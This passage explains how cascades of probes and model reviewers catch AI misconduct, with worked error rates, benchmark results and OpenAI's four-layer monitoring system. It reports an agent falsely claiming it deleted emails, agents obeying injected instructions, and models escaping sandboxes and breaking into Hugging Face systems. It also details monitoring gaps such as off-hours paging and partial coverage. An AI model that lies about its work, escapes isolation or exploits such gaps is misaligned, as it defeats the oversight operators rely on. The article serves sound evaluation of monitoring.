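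The cascade misses about 14 bad exchanges a day. The probe doesn't flag ten of them, and the reviewer clears the other four or five. If the reviewer checked all traffic, it would miss only five, but it would have to read a million exchanges instead of 10,000 and raise 9,999 false alarms. The table shows how the precision of the probe and the cascade changes with the base rate.

| Bad exchanges per million | Precision of the probe alone | Precision of the cascade |
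|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 48% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 46% |
| 1 | 0.009% | 0.8% |

For very rare misconduct, even the cascade produces mostly false alarms.

A reviewer also makes it practical to lower the probe's threshold. Suppose a lower threshold catches 95 of the bad exchanges instead of 90, but flags 3% of the harmless ones. Without a reviewer, the change adds about 20,000 false alarms. With one, people see roughly five more bad exchanges and 200 more harmless ones, though the reviewer has to read three times as much. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend starting with a probe and passing suspicious cases to a language model.

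The reviewer can't catch anything the probe fails to flag. An operator can check for misses by sending the reviewer a random 5% of the unflagged traffic. In the example, this adds about 49,500 exchanges a day, and the sample contains one of the ten missed cases every two days on average. It also adds about 495 false alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, people would need 57 hours a day to check all the alarms, instead of 15.

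Reviewing the sample catches few bad exchanges, but it lets the operator estimate how many the probe misses. In 30 days, the reviewer would find about 14 missed cases. After adjusting for the sample size and the reviewer's own misses, that suggests the probe misses ten cases a day. Because the reviewer finds so few cases, the true number could plausibly be between five and 17 a day, which would put the probe's detection rate between about 85% and 94%.

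### When two monitors make the same mistakes

The figure of 100 false alarms a day holds only if the two monitors' errors are unrelated, but both may flag an innocent question about network security. If the reviewer flags 20% of the harmless exchanges that the probe sends it, people get 2,000 false alarms a day. The reviewer could still have a 1% false-positive rate in a test on ordinary traffic, because those 2,000 would be only a fifth of the false alarms it would raise if it reviewed all traffic.

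The next table compares independent errors with the extreme case in which they overlap completely. In that case, the reviewer's five misses are among the probe's ten, and both monitors flag the same harmless exchanges.

| When the system raises an alarm | Independent errors | Completely overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag the exchange | 86 bad, 100 harmless | 90 bad, 9,999 harmless |
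| Either monitor flags the exchange | 99.5 bad, 19,898 harmless | 95 bad, 9,999 harmless |

If the reviewer flags everything the probe flags, combining the two adds nothing. Requiring both flags gives the same result as the probe alone, and accepting either gives the same result as the reviewer alone.

Overlap also distorts the estimate from the random sample. If the reviewer misses half of the cases that the probe missed, it finds seven or eight in a month, and the operator wrongly concludes that the probe misses only about five a day. To measure overlap, the operator has to run both monitors on the same labelled cases and count how often they fail together, because overlap can't be calculated from their separate detection rates. Monitors are more likely to fail together when they read the same evidence or were trained on the same labels, so a network log is often a better second check than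 another model reading the same transcript.

### What a high AUROC can hide

Suppose a monitor scores 2% of harmless cases above every bad case and the other 98% below every bad case. Its AUROC is 0.98, but at a 1% false-positive rate it catches none of the bad cases.

The probe in *AgentDecept* is a less extreme example. This benchmark gives agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and puts them under pressure with, for example, conflicting orders or broken tools. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model labelled such cases by comparing the agents' reports with records of what had happened. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to recognise false claims.

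On transcripts from Gemini, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979. The table gives its detection rate at three thresholds.

| False positives per harmless turn | Runs with false claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

The table reports detection per run but false positives per turn. Runs average 16 turns across the benchmark. If false alarms were independent from turn to turn, the 2% threshold would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of harmless runs of that length.

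The true figure is probably much lower. The case counts beside the AUROC suggest that it compares whole runs. If so, a harmless run outscored a bad one in only 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% threshold the probe missed 43% of the bad runs, and every harmless run that raised an alarm outscored all of those missed runs. If more than about 5% of harmless runs had raised an alarm, these pairs alone would have exceeded 2.1% of the total, so the false alarms must have clustered in a few runs. An operator would still want the false alarm rate per run reported directly, and a test on more than 37 bad runs. With so few, the 56.8% detection rate could reflect a true rate from about 41% to 71%.

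### Turning a score into an alarm

Changing the unit can change a false-positive rate a great deal. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, considers a harmless task that gives a monitor n chances to raise an alarm, each with a false-positive rate of p. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5%, this comes to 23% for five chances, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. If the errors are related, the rate for ten chances can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator whose staff investigate whole tasks should therefore set the threshold using the highest score in each harmless task rather than the score of every turn.

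The operator also has to decide when to read the score and how far ahead the monitor should predict. Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results containing planted instructions. The agent was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The monitor read the agent's activations at the agent's first request after receiving the planted text, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions. A monitor that could also read the agent's later actions could predict this more easily but might raise the alarm too late.

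Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A case counted towards the false-positive rate if the monitor flagged any harmless attempt, and towards the detection rate if it flagged any harmful one. This scoring suits a system that retries tasks. A system that runs each task once, or stops at the first alarm, would need its own threshold and test.

One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once.

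Thresholds can also stop working when the traffic changes. Gao set thresholds for two other monitors on one group of AgentDojo cases, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. On new cases, the false alarm rates were 18.7% and 20%. If the two groups had been alike, a rate of 18.7% or more would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The code, the agent and the thresholds were the same, so the new tasks probably caused the increase.

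False alarms also clustered in tasks involving Slack, the workplace messaging service. At the 5% setting, a monitor that read only text flagged 14% of harmless Slack cases, compared with 2.7% of harmless cases overall.

Setting a threshold also takes enough independent harmless cases. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m of them. If a share α of harmless traffic really scores above some level, the chance that none of the m cases does is (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is no higher than α, the operator needs

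(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05.

That takes 59 cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. In a test on a web-based business program, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87. Ten turns from each of six tasks wouldn't meet the 5% requirement, because turns from the same task aren't independent.

Probes can still be useful despite these failures. In Gao's two tests without agents, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs, and from 61% to 72% for predicting refusals. The agent tests used one small model and relatively few cases, so they are better evidence that a threshold can fail than of how often it will.

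An operator who chooses a probe by its AUROC may pick the wrong one. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-positive setting it caught more cases and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection worse, so the method isn't reliable.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the company's internal cascade, which looks for misconduct by the model itself rather than misuse by people, as the Anthropic and Google systems do. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* summarises the design.

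| Layer | What it reads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's activations | Flagged activity goes to Layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious cases go to Layer 2 |
| 2: investigative agents | The available transcripts and the purpose of the task | The agents reconstruct events, running code in isolation if necessary |
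| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents, alongside the transcript | A security investigator decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the extra false alarms. It adds the random 5% because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. The fourth layer covers only sensitive work, such as evaluations and training runs. For other work, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

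Reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, as does the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the rates from the earlier example, skipping the probes would raise the number of bad exchanges caught from 86 to 95, but the reviewer would have to read everything. For these runs and Codex traffic, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises earlier material to free up space. OpenAI is also moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, since a single turn can be long.

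The four layers may not fail independently. Layers 1 and 2 both use language models that read the agent's transcript, so both could be weaker when the agent's reasoning reveals little, as GPT-6 Astra's sometimes does. Layer 3 adds evidence that the agent didn't write, which should help it reject false alarms. But it investigates what the earlier layers pass on, so a case they all miss may never reach it.

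The system has had at least one success. In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

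OpenAI also tested its new monitors by replaying recorded behaviour from a real incident. In July, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face.

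OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, so detecting it is a much easier test than detecting something new. One replayed attack also gives no information about false alarms. September's escape is stronger evidence because the monitors caught it live, though one case can't establish a detection rate.

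### How much traffic the monitors see

OpenAI's misconduct monitors weren't running during the July evaluations, so they couldn't detect anything there, however good they were. A monitor's overall detection rate is its detection rate on the traffic it sees multiplied by its coverage, the share of relevant traffic that passes through it. The example cascade catches 86 of the 100 bad exchanges at full coverage, 80 at 94% coverage, and 64 at 75%.

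This arithmetic assumes that misconduct is equally common in the traffic left out, which may be optimistic. Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). At that rate, an agent would have to misbehave about 350 times for the sample to have an even chance of including at least one instance.

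A coverage figure also depends on which traffic counts as relevant. OpenAI reported in March that coverage of its internal coding agents was above 99.9%. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), from a joint exercise by METR and the safety group Redwood Research, estimated that 75% to 94% of the relevant internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring in mid-2026. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws the exercise found, according to Diario TI.

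OpenAI now states that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, as well as all internal Codex traffic. It says it also monitors most kinds of work done by somewhat weaker models. To verify this, an auditor would have to compare the monitor's records with an independent record of everything the models did, such as the inference servers' request logs.

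### Who acts on an alarm, and when

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it in time. If the cascade covers 94% of traffic but responders act on only half of its alarms in time, it prevents harm in 40 of the 100 bad exchanges.

At OpenAI, high-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes where paging is switched on, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. But Diario TI reports that outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, paging runs only during working hours, and that it is off for internal Codex traffic. An alert at 6 pm on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday, more than twice as long as the 30-hour warning in the replay. The July escape happened during an evaluation, not a training run, so stopping a similar escape on a weekend might depend on the automatic pause.

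OpenAI doesn't routinely pass customers' flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the feature is available, the system pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found, but a user who asked for the misconduct is poorly placed to review it. Companies can also have alerts sent to their security teams, which helps only if they have someone to receive them.

The threshold should also depend on what the operator does when an exchange is flagged. Blocking every exchange the probe flags would interrupt 111 harmless exchanges for each bad one, so it makes sense only if a missed bad exchange does more than 111 times as much harm as a needless interruption. Blocking only what the reviewer also flags would interrupt 1.2 harmless exchanges for each bad one. An operator could reasonably use the probe only to choose what the reviewer reads, and block only what the reviewer flags.

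NDTV Profit reports that when a monitor flags a training example, OpenAI keeps the example in the training data and doesn't lower the model's reward, to avoid teaching models to hide misconduct. OpenAI investigates the flag separately so that training doesn't have to wait, but the model may already have acted by the time the investigation ends.

### Checking a claimed detection rate

Someone who hears that a monitor catches 90% of misconduct should ask for the following:

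1. The unit. Check whether detection and false positives both refer to a turn, an exchange, a whole task or a set of retries.
2. The false-positive rate at the same threshold, converted into false alarms per day on the service's own traffic.
3. The data that set the threshold. They should be separate from the test data, include enough independent harmless cases and resemble current traffic, with results for each important kind of task.
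4. The number of bad cases. Ninety caught out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 95%.
5. The source of the labels. If the reviewer, or a similar model, decided which cases were bad, the test may leave out the cases that both would miss.
6. The joint result for the whole cascade, measured on the same cases. Multiplying separately measured rates assumes that the errors are independent.
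7. The coverage, including which kinds of work the monitor doesn't see and who counted them.
8. The conditions of the test. A live test is more informative than a replay of a known incident, and a test in which someone tries to evade the monitor is more informative still. Models can also behave differently in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respect warnings more often in production than in comparable evaluations.
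9. The time from the bad action to an effective response, at night and on weekends as well as during office hours.
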